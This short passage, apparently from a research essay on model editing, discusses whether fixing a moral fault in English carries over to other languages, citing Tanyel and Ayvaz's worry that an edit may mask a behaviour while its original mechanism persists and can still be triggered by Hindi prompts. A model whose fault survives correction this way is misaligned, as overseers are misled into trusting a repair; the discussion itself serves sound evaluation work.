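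A developer who finds a fault in English may also hope that one correction will fix it in every language. A shared evaluation makes that more likely, provided the correction acts on the components the model uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the possibility that an edit trained to remove a behaviour could suppress it through a different mechanism and leave the original mechanism in place. If that happened with a moral fault, the English verdicts would look repaired while Hindi prompts could still trigger the original mechanism, so the developer would have to test the correction in each language.
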